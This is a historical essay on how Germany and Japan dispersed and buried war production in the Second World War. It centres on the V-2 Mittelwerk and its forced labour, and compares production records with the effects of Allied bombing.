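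Their list also shows the disadvantages of burying only one stage of production. Goldfisch, in a damp mine, made parts for a customer at the other end of the country, so it also had the transport problems of a dispersed plant. A forge and an assembly line on the site would have reduced the number of journeys, but the plant would still have had to bring in steel and send out engines. An underground power station would have needed fuel as well, which in wartime Germany usually meant coal delivered by rail. These additions could have kept the plant running through a short interruption, but not through months of attacks on the railway.

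The Survey's report gives no output figure for Goldfisch, so readers cannot use it to work out how much engine production was lost because of the move. It says the workers lived in nearby towns but does not mention the concentration camp at Neckarelz, on which Brückler cites two separate studies.

### An oil refinery inside a hill

After the Allies began attacking oil plants in May 1944, Geilenberg's emergency staff received priority over almost everything else, including the aircraft industry. His planners intended to build six underground refineries, code-named Dachs ("badger"). Dachs I, at Porta, was meant to produce lubricating oil for aircraft engines. Refining this oil takes several linked steps, and the planners thought it impractical to split them between sites, so they needed one large space.

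Ambi-Budd, a Berlin firm that made airframes, already occupied that space. Builders had begun enlarging the lower part of the quarry for the firm in March 1944. They finished the first 54,000 square feet in eleven weeks, and by August Ambi-Budd had moved in almost all its machinery. It then had to give up the space to Deurag-Nerag, a refinery company from Misburg, near Hanover, that produced 40 per cent of Germany's aircraft engine oil.

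Deurag-Nerag began moving in October. Three parallel galleries ran about 500 feet into the hill. Workers bricked one up into storage tanks and fitted the refining equipment into the other two, with only a few feet between the machinery and the rock in places. The plant was going to make lubricating oil but not petrol, because fumes could collect in the closed space and catch fire. The engineers still installed a fan that could move about 176,000 cubic feet of air a minute, but American inspectors found the airflow inadequate and condensation everywhere.

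Important parts of the refinery remained outside the rock. The tanks for finished oil stood in the open on the hillside, and the only working boiler was also outside, although there were plans to move it in. Pumps drew cooling water from the Weser, and a buried cable brought electricity from elsewhere. Bombers could have stopped the plant by hitting the tanks or the pumps.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. *Chapter Two Porta Westfalica* gives American figures of RM 27 million and 1.22 million man-days, probably from the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Underground and dispersal plants in Greater Germany* (1947). An Allied technical intelligence team estimated only RM 15 million for the refinery and the valve factory together. The labour figure is also doubtful, because it would have required about 3,100 people working every day from the start of digging to the end of the war, and the same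 source lists only 2,300 workers.

The intelligence team's accounts are more useful for showing how the money was divided. Excavation cost RM 1.93 million, about 13 per cent of the team's total for both plants. Most of the money went on fitting out the space, which also took longer than the digging. The builders started with an old quarry, and a new tunnel would have taken more time and money.

Dachs I was about 85 per cent complete at the end of the war, and American officers thought it was within six weeks of starting production. *Chapter Two Porta Westfalica* concludes that it proved the underground factory viable, which goes too far because the refinery never produced any oil. Dachs I does show that German engineers could fit an indivisible process into a hill in about seven months if most of the excavation had already been done.

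### Forest factories

The Survey's aircraft staff thought the forest factory, a cluster of cheap wooden workshops hidden under trees, was in many ways Germany's most successful form of dispersal. Messerschmitt built more than a dozen in southern Germany, mainly for the Me 262 jet fighter. It had already tried ordinary dispersal and underground plants, and decided that building in the woods near its Augsburg works was the quickest way to avoid the bombers.

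The factory at Horgau, seven miles west of Augsburg, was a typical forest plant. It had 21 wooden buildings, seven of them barracks, with about 25,000 square feet of floor space in all. The wing shop was 300 feet long but only 50 feet wide. Builders painted the roofs green, and the treetops met above them. The factory's 845 workers, on two shifts, made wings, nose sections and tail sections. Workers at another forest plant nearby assembled the aircraft, and pilots then used the Autobahn beside the woods as a runway for test flights.

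The Allies never found the exact location of any forest factory, but they did notice aircraft using the motorway. Allied fighters destroyed many Me 262s that stood half-hidden beside it, so the trees protected the workshops better than the finished aircraft. The factories' record is short because Germany had only a few of them and used them only in the last months of the war. Their wooden buildings, full of machinery, would have been very easy to burn if the Allies had discovered them.

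At the US Strategic Bombing Survey's request, Messerschmitt compared its forest factory at Gauting with its underground plant at Kematen:

| | Gauting (forest) | Kematen (underground) |
|---|---|---|
| Production floor planned | 60,000 sq ft | 45,000 sq ft |
| Production floor built | 60,000 sq ft | 27,000 sq ft |
| Other floor planned | 100,000 sq ft | 41,600 sq ft |
| Other floor built | 100,000 sq ft | None |
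| Construction time planned | 2 months | 8 months |
| Construction time taken | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost | RM 700,000 | RM 4,076,000 |
| Production workers | 1,200 | 729 |
| Working time lost to raids | 50 hours a month | None |

Gauting cost about RM 12 per square foot of production floor and Kematen about RM 151, nearly thirteen times as much. The 50 hours a month lost to raids were about a sixth of working time on the 72-hour week common in the industry. Allowing for this lost time narrows the gap only slightly, raising the cost at Gauting to about RM 14 per square foot in effective use.

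These figures don't establish a general cost ratio between underground and forest plants. Kematen was unfinished, which makes its cost per square foot look high. Dividing the same spending by its full production area gives about RM 91 per square foot, but finishing the plant would presumably have required more money. Messerschmitt also compiled the figures after it had come to prefer forest factories, and it chose which two plants to compare.

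Records from Porta show that the cost of an underground plant depended heavily on how much had already been dug. The Air Ministry spent RM 480,000 converting an ore-exploration tunnel half a mile long and 13 feet wide, or about 34,000 square feet. That is RM 14 per square foot, close to the cost at Gauting, and it covered a concrete floor, electricity, water, ventilation and drainage. Concentration-camp prisoners did the work, so the accounts understate what it would have cost with paid labour. At Dachs I, excavation alone cost between RM 28 and RM 40 per square foot, depending on which floor measurement is right. A state that starts with a dry, level mine might therefore pay little more than for wooden sheds, but one that has to cut new chambers could pay many times as much.

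The forest factory also cost little because it made sections of a small fighter, which workers could build in a narrow shed with light equipment. Deurag-Nerag's distillation columns would not have fit in such a shed, and a large refinery's tanks and railway sidings would have been much harder to hide than 21 huts.

### Concrete bunkers and other unfinished plants

By the end of the war Germany was also building above-ground factories meant to withstand the heaviest known bombs. Trouble with scattered plants and mines had convinced the High Command that it needed large, level spaces under concrete, much like the submarine pens. Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern's *The Jägerstab*, a local history page, describes the same progression within the Fighter Staff. The staff first planned to convert existing caves and tunnels quickly, but soon decided to dig new galleries and build partly sunken bunkers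 as well. Concentration-camp prisoners made up most of the workforce for these moves.

Each bunker was to be a concrete dome about 80 feet high, with three or four storeys and about a million square feet of floor. Its roof and walls would be 20 to 30 feet thick, and the curve was supposed to deflect bombs. According to Gilbert, the builders chose a hill of the right shape, covered it with concrete and then dug out the earth underneath. This avoided the lifts and narrow galleries of the mines, but it took enormous quantities of cement and steel, and both ran short.

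Sources differ on how far the programme got. The US Strategic Bombing Survey lists two bunkers, at Kaufering and Mühldorf in Bavaria, each about half complete, and three more that were only projected. Gilbert writes that officials planned eleven and started five. According to Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern's *Underground relocations and workplaces*, builders began three around Landsberg, close to Kaufering. With Mühldorf that makes at least four, which fits Gilbert's count better than the Survey's. The same page states that one of the three, Weingut II, was 70 per cent complete when work stopped. Planners expected up to 10,000 people to work each shift in a bunker and wanted about 300 aircraft a month. None of the bunkers went into production.

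Kahla, near Weimar, was the largest underground production complex in Germany. Messerschmitt planned to build the Me 262 entirely underground, in converted mines there and at nearby Kammsdorf, and to reach 1,000 aircraft a month by the end of 1945. The tools were in place by March 1945, when production was due to begin, but the plant had scarcely started work when the war ended. In Bavaria, Dornier had begun an underground factory at Überlingen early in 1944. The British inspectors Horwarth, Smith and colleagues visited the company in July 1945 and recorded plans for 47,000 square yards of floor space and some 9,000 workers on three shifts.

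Shortages delayed other projects. At Häverstädt, near Porta, builders began enlarging a tunnel in October 1944 but had too few workers, and the electricity was off one day a week. They had completed about a fifth of the planned space when the authorities cancelled the scheme in November.

A finished shelter did not protect a firm that had not moved in. The half-mile ore tunnel at Porta was ready in June 1944, and three firms competed for it. The winner, Eisenwerk Weserhütte, which made anti-aircraft weapons, did not start moving until the end of January 1945 and took only 11 per cent of its machines. On 30 March, when production in the tunnel was about to begin, bombs destroyed half of the workshops and machines that the firm had left above ground.

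## The Mittelwerk: archives and testimony on V-2 production in tunnels

Germany's most successful underground factory was the Mittelwerk ("Central Works"), which built the V-2 rocket inside a hill near Nordhausen, in the southern Harz. It produced about 6,000 rockets between the end of 1943 and March 1945, and no air raid hit it. Much of what the US Strategic Bombing Survey reported about the plant came from its general director, Georg Rickhey, who had reason to present it as well run. The American army tried him in 1947 but acquitted him because the case dealt only with individual acts of mistreatment, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*. Historians have pieced together the prisoners' experience from trial papers, survivors' accounts, and what remains of the camp's and company's files.

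### From Peenemünde to the Kohnstein

The V-2 was a liquid-fuelled missile about 45 feet long that carried a one-ton warhead up to 210 miles. The German army developed it at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. In July 1943 Hitler ordered series production, with a target of 2,000 a month. By then British intelligence was certain, based on agents, prisoners of war and photographs, that the Germans had been developing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde, according to a report of 26 June 1943 reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons*.

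On the night of 17 August, British bombers dropped 1,600 tons of high explosive and 250 tons of incendiaries on Peenemünde. The National Collection of Aerial Photography, a British archive, states that they hit no important part of the site, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey thought the raid had delayed the rocket by two months at most. But the raid led Hitler to order production underground, and within days officials chose a set of tunnels under the Kohnstein, a hill just outside Nordhausen.

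Assembly equipment came from Peenemünde and from two unfinished plants at Friedrichshafen and Wiener Neustadt. The rocket programme was therefore concentrating its final assembly six months before the aircraft industry received the order to disperse, so it could keep its supervisors and tooling together.

On 21 September Speer's ministry founded a state-owned company, Mittelwerk GmbH, to run the factory. The Survey said that the SS directly ran the company. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, drawing on later archival research, says that the company never formally left the ministry's control, although Hans Kammler, the head of SS construction, was the dominant figure throughout.

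### A fuel depot that suited rockets

A state company had been digging the tunnels since 1936 to store oil and petrol. Gilbert was wrong to write that the Germans had built them for the factory, and the mistake matters because the builders of 1943 started with seven years' work already done.

Two roughly parallel main tunnels, each about 5,700 feet long, ran through the hill, and 46 or 47 cross tunnels joined them like the rungs of a ladder. The main tunnels were about 35 feet wide and 25 feet high, and the cross tunnels were slightly smaller. The rock above them was between 140 and 200 feet thick. Gilbert put the working space at about 1,000,000 square feet, while the Survey gives 1,200,000 for the end of the war, when the plant was still expanding.

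The site had few of the problems of other underground plants. It had four entrances at ground level, so workers and materials did not have to wait for a lift. The rock was anhydrite, a dry mineral that did not corrode machines and gave off little dust. Ducts carried temperature-controlled air to all the tunnels, and white waterproof paint reduced damp and improved the lighting. Standard-gauge railway tracks ran into both main tunnels, so workers could load finished rockets onto wagons out of sight of aircraft.

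A V-2 was long but only about six feet across, so it could travel lengthwise down a main tunnel while workers made and stored parts in the cross tunnels on either side. Planners originally intended the Mittelwerk to do only final assembly, but air raids on suppliers persuaded them to make most of the rocket there too, except the pump and turbine, the fuel tanks and the control units. They also arranged three sources for nearly every component still made elsewhere, any two of which could meet the whole demand.

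Building one design in one place quickly reduced the labour needed per rocket. Rickhey estimated that the hundredth rocket took 17,000 man-hours and the thousandth 7,500, and that the ten-thousandth would have taken 3,500. By his figures, each doubling of total output cut the hours per rocket by about a fifth.

### Output month by month

Prisoners started assembling rockets in late December 1943, four months after the first prisoners reached the hill. Three sets of figures cover the plant's output from then on.

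| Month | Rickhey's estimate | *German V-Weapon* | Speer's ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1944 | 20 | 50 | |
| February | 30 | 86 | |
| March | 150 | 170 | |
| April | 150 | 253 | |
| May | 300 | 437 | |
| June | 250 | 132 | |
| July | 250 | 86 | |
| August | 250 | 374 | 1,626 (all output before September) |
| September | 500 | 629 | 601 |
| October | 650 | 628 | 650 |
| November | 750 | 662 | 650 |
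| December | 850 | 613 | 618 |
| January 1945 | 750 | 690 | 700 |
| February | 800 | 617 | 616 |
| March | 700 | 490 | 490 |
| Total | 6,400 | 5,917 | 5,951 |

Rickhey gave round numbers, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey suspected that his figures for 1945 were targets rather than output. The web page *German V-Weapon* cites no source for its V-2 figures, so they can serve only as a cross-check. However, they agree closely with the ministry's figures and show a slump in the summer of 1944 that does not appear in Rickhey's estimates.

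Other evidence confirms the slump. Early in 1944 about 80 per cent of the rockets fired burst in the air before reaching the target. Engineers needed three months to correct the fault, and in June Hitler cut production to 156 a month until they fixed it. The tunnels protected the production line, but for half a year it built rockets that mostly didn't work.

V-2 output passed 600 a month in September 1944, thirteen months after the decision to move, and stayed above that level until February 1945. The best month was January 1945, with about 700, or about a third of the 2,000 a month that planners had wanted in 1943. The ministry's records don't show the plant reaching its later target of about 900, which the Survey gives as the maximum output.

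Many of these rockets were never fired at Allied targets. Rickhey thought that tests had used up about 3,000, and Germany fired just over 3,000 at the Allies. Even counting the 500 or so built at Peenemünde, those figures leave only a few hundred rockets for all other losses. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen* reports that Allied aircraft destroyed many rockets before they reached the launch sites, so Rickhey's figure for tests is probably too high.

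From the summer of 1944 the plant also assembled the V-1 flying bomb, a much simpler weapon that Volkswagen had been making above ground. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum puts the plant's V-1 output between November and March at 6,000. Rickhey estimated 8,450 for the same months, which is another reason to think his numbers are too high.

### The Junkers engine works

In the late spring of 1944 Junkers, backed by the Fighter Staff, took over the northern part of the tunnels for an aircraft-engine plant, the Nordwerk. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum puts the area it took at 40 per cent of the total, and the Survey puts it at about half. The Mittelwerk had to fit its rocket line into the southern part while engineers were still trying to stop the V-2 from bursting, so the takeover probably contributed to the summer slump.

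The Nordwerk built the Jumo 004 jet engine, which powered the Me 262, and the Jumo 213, a new piston engine. The Survey blamed a serious drop in Junkers' output on the move and on the end of production of an older engine. But by December 1944 Junkers was making more engines, across all types and plants, than ever before. It had built about 6,000 Jumo 004s by the end of the war, though there is no separate figure for the tunnels.

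Junkers lost three months of engine production in the move, a modest loss for a plant that then had good protection. That figure leaves out the work of digging, wiring and ventilating the space, which other people had already done, and the room that the Mittelwerk gave up to Junkers.

### Who did the work, and how many died

On 28 August 1943 the SS brought 107 prisoners from the Buchenwald concentration camp to the Kohnstein as the first inmates of a new subcamp called Dora. The memorial-site guide *KZ Gedenkstätte Mittelbau Dora* puts the number of inmates at more than 3,000 by the end of September and more than 10,000 by the end of December. To turn the depot into a factory, they hauled out storage tanks, blasted one of the main tunnels through to the far side of the hill and brought in machinery. The US Strategic Bombing Survey wrote that only minor changes had been necessary, which is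 misleading.

Kammler gave little priority to building barracks, because that would have taken workers away from the tunnels. Thousands of prisoners therefore slept underground, in bunks four levels high, beside the blasting. Some didn't see daylight for months. They worked twelve hours a day in dust and fumes. They had little water and used oil barrels cut in half as toilets. Pneumonia, tuberculosis, typhoid and dysentery spread through the tunnels. The camp registered five deaths in September and 669 in January.

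Almost 2,900 people died at Dora between October 1943 and March 1944. The SS also sent three transports, each of a thousand very ill or dying prisoners, to the camps at Majdanek and Bergen-Belsen. Counting these prisoners, nearly 6,000 people died in about seven months of construction. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Slave Labor* gives a similar figure of more than 6,000.

The death rate fell sharply in the spring of 1944, when the heaviest tunnelling was over and the survivors moved into barracks. The Mittelwerk now employed 5,000 to 6,000 prisoners on its production lines, alongside 2,000 to 3,000 German civilians. It wanted trained workers it would not have to keep replacing, so it picked mostly West Europeans for the skilled jobs and supplied shoes and camp canteen vouchers. But the violence continued, and in June 1944 Rickhey and another manager issued a confidential order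 forbidding German employees to beat prisoners or stab them with sharp instruments. The SS hanged prisoners for sabotage, often on little evidence, although the US Holocaust Memorial Museum concludes that sabotage doesn't explain the rocket's frequent failures.

The lower death rate on the assembly line is partly deceptive, because many prisoners exhausted by the work there died elsewhere. The historian Jens-Christian Wagner describes a system of "mobile selection", in which the SS moved exhausted prisoners to harsher work, to other camps or to blocks where it left them to die.

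Most of the later deaths had little to do with rocket production. Wagner (2015), in *Produktion des Todes*, the standard history of the camp, shows that only a minority of the prisoners worked on rocket assembly after the spring of 1944. Most of the others lived in subcamps such as Ellrich and Harzungen and built new tunnels for the aircraft industry. In March 1945 the whole camp system, by then called Mittelbau, held about 40,000 people. Fewer than 6,000 prisoners at the main camp, plus those at a few small subcamps, worked in production.

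Conditions became far worse in the last months. More than 16,000 prisoners arrived from Auschwitz, Gross-Rosen and other camps that the SS was evacuating, many of them close to death. About 6,000 people died at one subcamp, which occupied a former barracks in Nordhausen and existed for only about three months. British bombs killed up to 1,500 of them on 3 and 4 April. Wagner estimates that more than 8,000 died when the SS then emptied the Mittelbau camps by train and on foot. Some of these counts may overlap, so their sum would not be a reliable total.

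The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *In-Depth Information* states that one-third of the more than 60,000 prisoners in the whole camp system did not survive. *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor* (Neufeld, 2020) puts the deaths at 20,000 to 25,000. Michael Neufeld, a Smithsonian curator, had calculated in *The Rocket and the Reich*, his history of the programme, that at least 10,000 of these deaths could be attributed to the V-2. That is more than one death for every rocket built, and about twice as many as the V-2 caused when fired at Allied targets. If his minimum is close to the truth, more than half of those 10,000 prisoners died while converting the tunnels, before the plant was producing rockets in any number.

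After the war, several of the rocket engineers published memoirs that presented the tunnels as the business of the SS alone. In an essay in *Raketen und Zwangsarbeit in Peenemünde* (2014), Wagner points out that Peenemünde engineers took part in the decision to move assembly underground. Some also sat on the ministry's rocket committee, whose duties included finding labour. The same volume reproduces a place card for Albin Sawatzki, a director at the tunnels, from a party the engineers held in December 1944. The drawing on it shows concentration-camp prisoners pulling a vehicle out of the mud.

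The building times at the Kohnstein are therefore no guide to what a lawful builder could achieve. The SS put some 10,000 prisoners into the hill within four months, made them live where they worked, and replaced those who died. Neither the company nor the SS paid for safe working conditions or decent housing, and the prisoners earned no ordinary wage, so the cost of the conversion is no guide either.

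### What the Allies knew and what limited output

The Allies estimated V-weapon production to within 10 per cent of the figures in the German ministry's files, much closer than their estimate of aircraft output for 1944. But this knowledge did not give them a way to stop production.

In late 1943 the Allies saw three options for countering Germany's V-weapons, according to an air force history published by the US Department of Defense. They could capture the rockets with ground troops, push the launchers out of range or destroy the weapons before launch. The first two had to wait for the invasion of France, so the Allies decided to bomb whatever V-weapon targets they could find. Some opponents thought the threat was a hoax to draw bombers away from Germany, and others considered the campaign a waste of aircraft.

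The Allies never attacked the tunnels directly, and the Survey's chapter on V-weapons doesn't record whether planners considered it. The Survey's staff judged that even a very well executed raid would have had only a temporary effect, although the railway lines, tunnel entrances, transformers and barracks were exposed. A raid on the barracks would also have killed prisoners, as the bombing of Nordhausen did in April 1945.

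The Mittelwerk depended on more vulnerable sites outside its tunnels. A single factory at Jenbach, in Austria, made the pump and turbine for every V-2, using specialised machines and skills that were hard to replace. Allied intelligence's failure to discover how much depended on this factory helped protect V-2 production. The tunnels also took their electricity from power stations at Bleicherode and Sondershausen, about ten miles away. The Survey thought that destroying these stations would have interrupted production for a while, but neither they nor the Jenbach factory was bombed.

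Bombing elsewhere did reduce output. The Survey put the indirect loss of V-weapon production at about 20 per cent, because sheet metal from the Ruhr sometimes ran short and components were hard to ship. Hitler probably settled for 900 rockets a month because supplies of sheet metal, liquid oxygen and alcohol were limited. Much of the alcohol came from potatoes grown in the east, and Germany lost that source as the Soviet army advanced.

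By March 1945, when the railways were failing, output had fallen to 490 V-2s. Work stopped on 1 April, and American troops reached Nordhausen ten days later. They shipped large numbers of rocket parts to the United States. Soviet forces took over the area in July and used some of the plant's facilities to assemble and refurbish more V-2s. Much of the equipment had therefore survived the war.

### The unfinished tunnels nearby

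Other sites around Nordhausen suggest that the Mittelwerk's existing tunnels mattered more than its SS leadership or supply of prisoners. From the spring of 1944, Kammler's staff started several more underground factories there, some of them close to the Mittelwerk, with the same leadership and supply of prisoners. By April 1945 the camp system had 39 subcamps, and prisoners in most of them had to dig tunnels. Yet Kammler's staff completed hardly any of the sites, according to the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *Mittelbau Subcamps Information and Memorial Site*. Neufeld writes that they completed none, and that several thousand people died in the attempt.

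Forced labour alone therefore does not explain why the Mittelwerk succeeded. The later projects began at least seven months after it and lacked its miles of existing tunnel with a railway running in. They also had to compete with one another for labour and materials as both became scarcer.

The Mittelwerk is good evidence that a state can keep a valuable weapon in production underground until an enemy army arrives. The plant took a year to reach a steady rate of production, even with an unusually suitable site, a product that fitted the tunnels and the highest priority in the war economy. The unfinished tunnels nearby suggest that Germany could not have done the same for most of its arms industry.

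## Production records from Germany and Japan: why protected plants stopped

The Mittelwerk was one of many German plants that slowed in early 1945 without serious bomb damage, because coal, power or parts no longer reached them. Monthly production figures give some idea of which shortages came first and which mattered most. Japan's war industry collapsed a few months later, but its dispersal went badly even though the main railways were still running.

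### Germany's output month by month

According to Gilbert, German munitions output peaked in July 1944 and did not collapse until March 1945. Allied bombers spent much of those eight months attacking oil plants and, from September, the railways. The Survey's summary (Air University Press edition) gives figures for several industries over this period.

| | Earlier in 1944 | September–October 1944 | December 1944 | Early 1945 |
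|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft per month | 4,007 (July) | 3,375 (September, fighters only) | 3,155 | – |
| Tanks and armoured vehicles per month | 1,616 (August) | 1,552, then 1,612 | 1,854 | – |
| Synthetic oil products, tons per month | 316,000 (before the attacks) | 17,000 (September) | – | – |
| Steel, tons per month | 2,570,000 (July) | – | 1,000,000 | – |
| Railway wagons loaded per week | 900,000 (mid-August) | 700,000 (late October) | 550,000 | 214,000 (early March) |
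| Coal wagons loaded per day, Essen division | 21,400 (start of year) | 12,000 | – | 9,000 (January) |

The July figure for aircraft comes from the US Strategic Bombing Survey's separate report on the aircraft industry.

Fuel production fell before aircraft production did. Bombers began attacking the synthetic oil plants on 12 May, and by September the plants' output of aviation petrol had dropped from 175,000 tons a month to 5,000. Fighter deliveries peaked that same month, and three months later the factories were still delivering more than 3,000 aircraft a month. The fuel shortage mainly affected flying. Engines got half an hour of final running-in instead of two hours, and pilot training, already short, was cut further.

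According to the Survey's summary, Germany virtually stopped making aircraft other than jets in January 1945 because it had no petrol for them. This may describe a decision rather than actual deliveries. Gilbert estimated that aircraft and anti-aircraft weapons together made up at least 40 per cent of German war industry, so if aircraft production had nearly stopped in January, munitions output should have fallen well before March.

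Heavy attacks on the German railways began in September, and weekly loadings fell by 22 per cent by the end of October and 39 per cent by late December. The waterways, which normally carried between a fifth and a quarter of all freight, were disrupted even more. On 23 September bombers cut the two canals that linked the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, with the north coast and central Germany. On 14 October a bomb set off a German demolition charge on a bridge at Cologne, which blocked the Rhine. Total industrial output nevertheless held up fairly well until the end of November, but in December output fell sharply in almost every industry.

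Railway attacks that began in September cannot have caused munitions output to peak in July, so the peak and the collapse need separate explanations. In the aircraft industry, the Fighter Staff had worked through its backlog of half-finished aircraft by July, and the dispersed plants were short of tooling. The collapse that winter fits the railway figures much better, and output could plausibly have lagged two or three months behind them if factories were drawing on their stocks.

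Small differences between months are weak evidence. In *The Wages of Destruction*, Adam Tooze argues that Speer and Saur knew how much the late surge in aircraft output would help their ministry's reputation, and that Allied interrogators accepted their account uncritically. The aircraft figures also depended on the weather, because the air force accepted an aircraft only after a test flight, so a cloudy month could push deliveries into the next one. Nearly a third of the fall in steel output between July and December came from Germany's loss of territory, not from bombing.

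### How dispersal made the railway crisis worse

The Survey argued that dispersal gave some immediate relief but eventually only added to the problems caused by the attacks on transport. Its account of the railways suggests why. Goods that did not fill a whole train had to go through marshalling yards, where railwaymen sorted wagons into trains by destination. These yards were among the main targets, so shipments of components and half-finished goods were the first to suffer, while coal shipments held up better.

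Dispersed aircraft firms constantly sent goods like these between their sites, so they depended on the kind of traffic that failed first. Lorries could not replace it, since commercial road haulage carried less than 3 per cent of German freight.

The tank industry fits this argument less well. By late summer 1944 it had expanded and dispersed its production, especially of engines and components. Tank plants came under heavier attack from August to October. Output dipped in September but rose to its wartime peak in December, when railway loadings were already down by 39 per cent.

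Truck production collapsed in the same months. Three plants made most of Germany's trucks. One raid on 6 August knocked out the Opel plant at Brandenburg, which never recovered, and raids in September and October did the same to Daimler-Benz. The Allies did not attack the Ford plant at Cologne, but its output fell sharply because they destroyed its component suppliers and bombed its power supply. By December, German truck production had fallen to about 35 per cent of its level in the first half of the year.

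Dispersed tank production grew while concentrated truck production collapsed, although both used the same railways. Tanks probably had priority over trucks for scarce wagons and materials, so dispersal doesn't explain the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that dispersal could keep protecting an industry for several months after the railways began to fail.

### Plants that stopped because their suppliers had

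Some plants stopped because they depended on another plant that the Allies had bombed. Schkopau, the largest synthetic rubber plant, needed hydrogen from the oil plant at Leuna and lost its production when the bombers hit Leuna. The rubber plant at Hüls ran on gas from the synthetic oil plants of the Ruhr, so its output fell heavily when those plants stopped in the summer of 1944. By the end of the year, Germany was making about 2,000 tons of synthetic rubber a month, a sixth of its wartime peak, and hardening the rubber plants would not have prevented the decline.

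Explosives production had a similar weakness. Two synthetic plants made 60 per cent of Germany's nitrogen and 40 per cent of its methanol, which explosives manufacturers needed. National nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons a month in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year. For a time the authorities kept munitions plants supplied by cutting farmers' allocation. When they could cut it no further, manufacturers had to fill shells with explosive mixed with rock salt.

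The Survey's staff found that most of the effect of bombing on the steelworks came from damage to electricity, gas, water and transport, although bombs also damaged some blast furnaces and rolling mills in the Ruhr. They concluded that Germany had more need to protect its basic industries and services than the factories that made finished weapons. But the underground programme was mostly for aircraft, aircraft parts and V-weapons, apart from a few projects such as the Dachs refineries.

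### The dispute over railways and oil

The Air University Press edition of the summary calls the attack on transport "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy". It stresses oil almost as much, mainly because of how fuel shortages affected the armed forces. In December 1944 the German army began its Ardennes offensive without enough fuel and counted on capturing Allied supplies. Many armoured units lost their tanks when the petrol ran out. Early in 1945, at a bridgehead on the Vistula, the Soviet army overran 1,200 German tanks that had no fuel.

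Gilbert agreed that oil was the most serious single factor in Germany's collapse but thought strategic attacks on transport had not been especially successful. He argued that much of the visible wreckage came from tactical air attacks supporting the advancing armies. Large gangs of workers could repair a marshalling yard quickly, and Germany moved more than a thousand trains through some of the worst-bombed yards to prepare the Ardennes offensive.

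Gilbert's example shows that military trains could still get through, but they had priority over all other traffic. Gilbert himself wrote that the Germans had sacrificed civilian goods traffic. Parts and coal for factories had to compete for the remaining capacity. The Survey thought the Ardennes build-up was probably the last movement on that scale that the railways could have managed in the west. His distinction between strategic and tactical attacks matters for judging the air forces, but not for explaining why factories were left waiting for parts.

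Four decades later, Alfred Mierzejewski tested these claims in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*, using German records that the Allied surveys had not seen or not fully used. Solly Zuckerman, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in 1990, was not neutral. He was a scientist who had drawn up the Allied plan for bombing railways before the invasion of France, and the book's findings vindicated him.

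According to Zuckerman, Mierzejewski found that the German economy depended almost completely on its railways, because more than 90 per cent of its energy supply relied on moving coal. Even sporadic bombing of railway centres had begun to destroy the economy by October 1944. Four months after the September attacks began, the exchange of coal and other vital goods had broken down, and every branch of industry was in decline or at a standstill. Mierzejewski considered the disruption of the marshalling yards the main cause. Oil, by contrast, was "not crucial to German industry".

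This fits the production figures and resolves much of the apparent disagreement over oil. A lack of oil crippled the army and air force, while a lack of coal and parts stopped the factories. The two shortages were connected, since the synthetic oil plants needed coal and depended on rail to ship their products.

In a message dated 20 October 1944, which the Allies intercepted, Speer reported that 30 to 50 per cent of all works in western Germany were at a standstill. He blamed damage to transport and a lack of power. The Survey, however, found that total German output held up through November. Both can be true if plants farther east kept working, but Speer may have exaggerated to get more resources. According to The New York Review of Books, the intelligence agencies rarely bothered to read the intercepts about the railways. Zuckerman thought a determined railway campaign might have ended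 the war several months earlier. The German records can show that the railways were close to failing in October, but not how quickly the army would have stopped fighting.

### The power stations that the Allies left alone

The lack of power that Speer mentioned relates to a long Allied debate about attacking German power stations. The Allies never carried out such an attack, partly because they believed the national grid could make up for a loss in one area by switching power from another. The Survey found this was wrong. Electricity was short from the start of the war, and secret minutes of the German planning committee record officials' fears that the Allies would discover how vulnerable the system was.

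Gilbert called this a missed opportunity to paralyse German industry. He wrote that most links in the grid could carry very little power. When raids on cities disabled many power sources late in the war, the authorities had to ration electricity to large parts of industry.

It's uncertain how well an attack on Germany's power stations would have worked. The Survey estimated that destroying five large stations would have removed 8 per cent of generating capacity, destroying 45 almost 40 per cent, and destroying 95 only a little over half. By comparison, only 16 plants made Germany's synthetic oil, and bombers had to return to one of them, Leuna, 22 times because its workers kept repairing it. The Survey expected power stations to take much longer to repair, so each raid would have had more effect, but the Allies never tested this.

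Even without such a campaign, raids on local generating stations could cut the power to a protected plant, as they did at Goldfisch.

### Japan's late dispersal

Japan increased its aircraft production from 700 a month in the summer of 1942 to 2,572 in September 1944. According to the Survey's summary of the Pacific war, the constant demand for more aircraft had kept Japan from dispersing production earlier. In late November 1944, American B-29 bombers began regular raids from the Mariana Islands, mainly against aircraft engine factories.

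The early raids were small and inaccurate. Up to 9 March 1945 the B-29s dropped 7,180 tons of bombs, and less than a tenth hit the target areas. But the raids damaged the main engine plants badly enough to convince the Japanese that all of these plants would eventually be destroyed, so they began a hasty, wholesale dispersal. The tunnels, scattered buildings, roads, railway spurs and power connections were not ready for the machines.

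Engine production had been falling since mid-1944 because Japan lacked cobalt, nickel and chrome for special steels, and dispersal made it fall steeply. At Mitsubishi's engine works in Nagoya, for example, dispersal had already slowed output to 129 engines in March 1945. According to Japanese officials, a raid on 7 April then destroyed 90 per cent of the plant's facilities, and the plant built only 15 engines that month.

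The Survey estimated how much plant capacity each industry had lost to bomb damage and to the dispersal that bombing forced. Comparing the remaining capacity with output in July 1945 gives a rough idea of what was limiting each industry's production.

| Industry | Capacity remaining | Output in July 1945, compared with 1944 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engines | 25% | 25% |
| Airframes | 40% | 40% |
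| Army ordnance | 70% | 45% |
| Naval ordnance | 72% | 43% |
| Shipbuilding | 85% | 25% |
| Aluminium | 65% (all light metals) | 9% |

The two figures are the same for engines and airframes, which suggests that aircraft firms were using all the capacity they had left. The comparison is only rough, because one figure is relative to capacity before the raids and the other to peak output in 1944. In the other industries, output was well below capacity, mostly because they lacked steel or imported raw materials.

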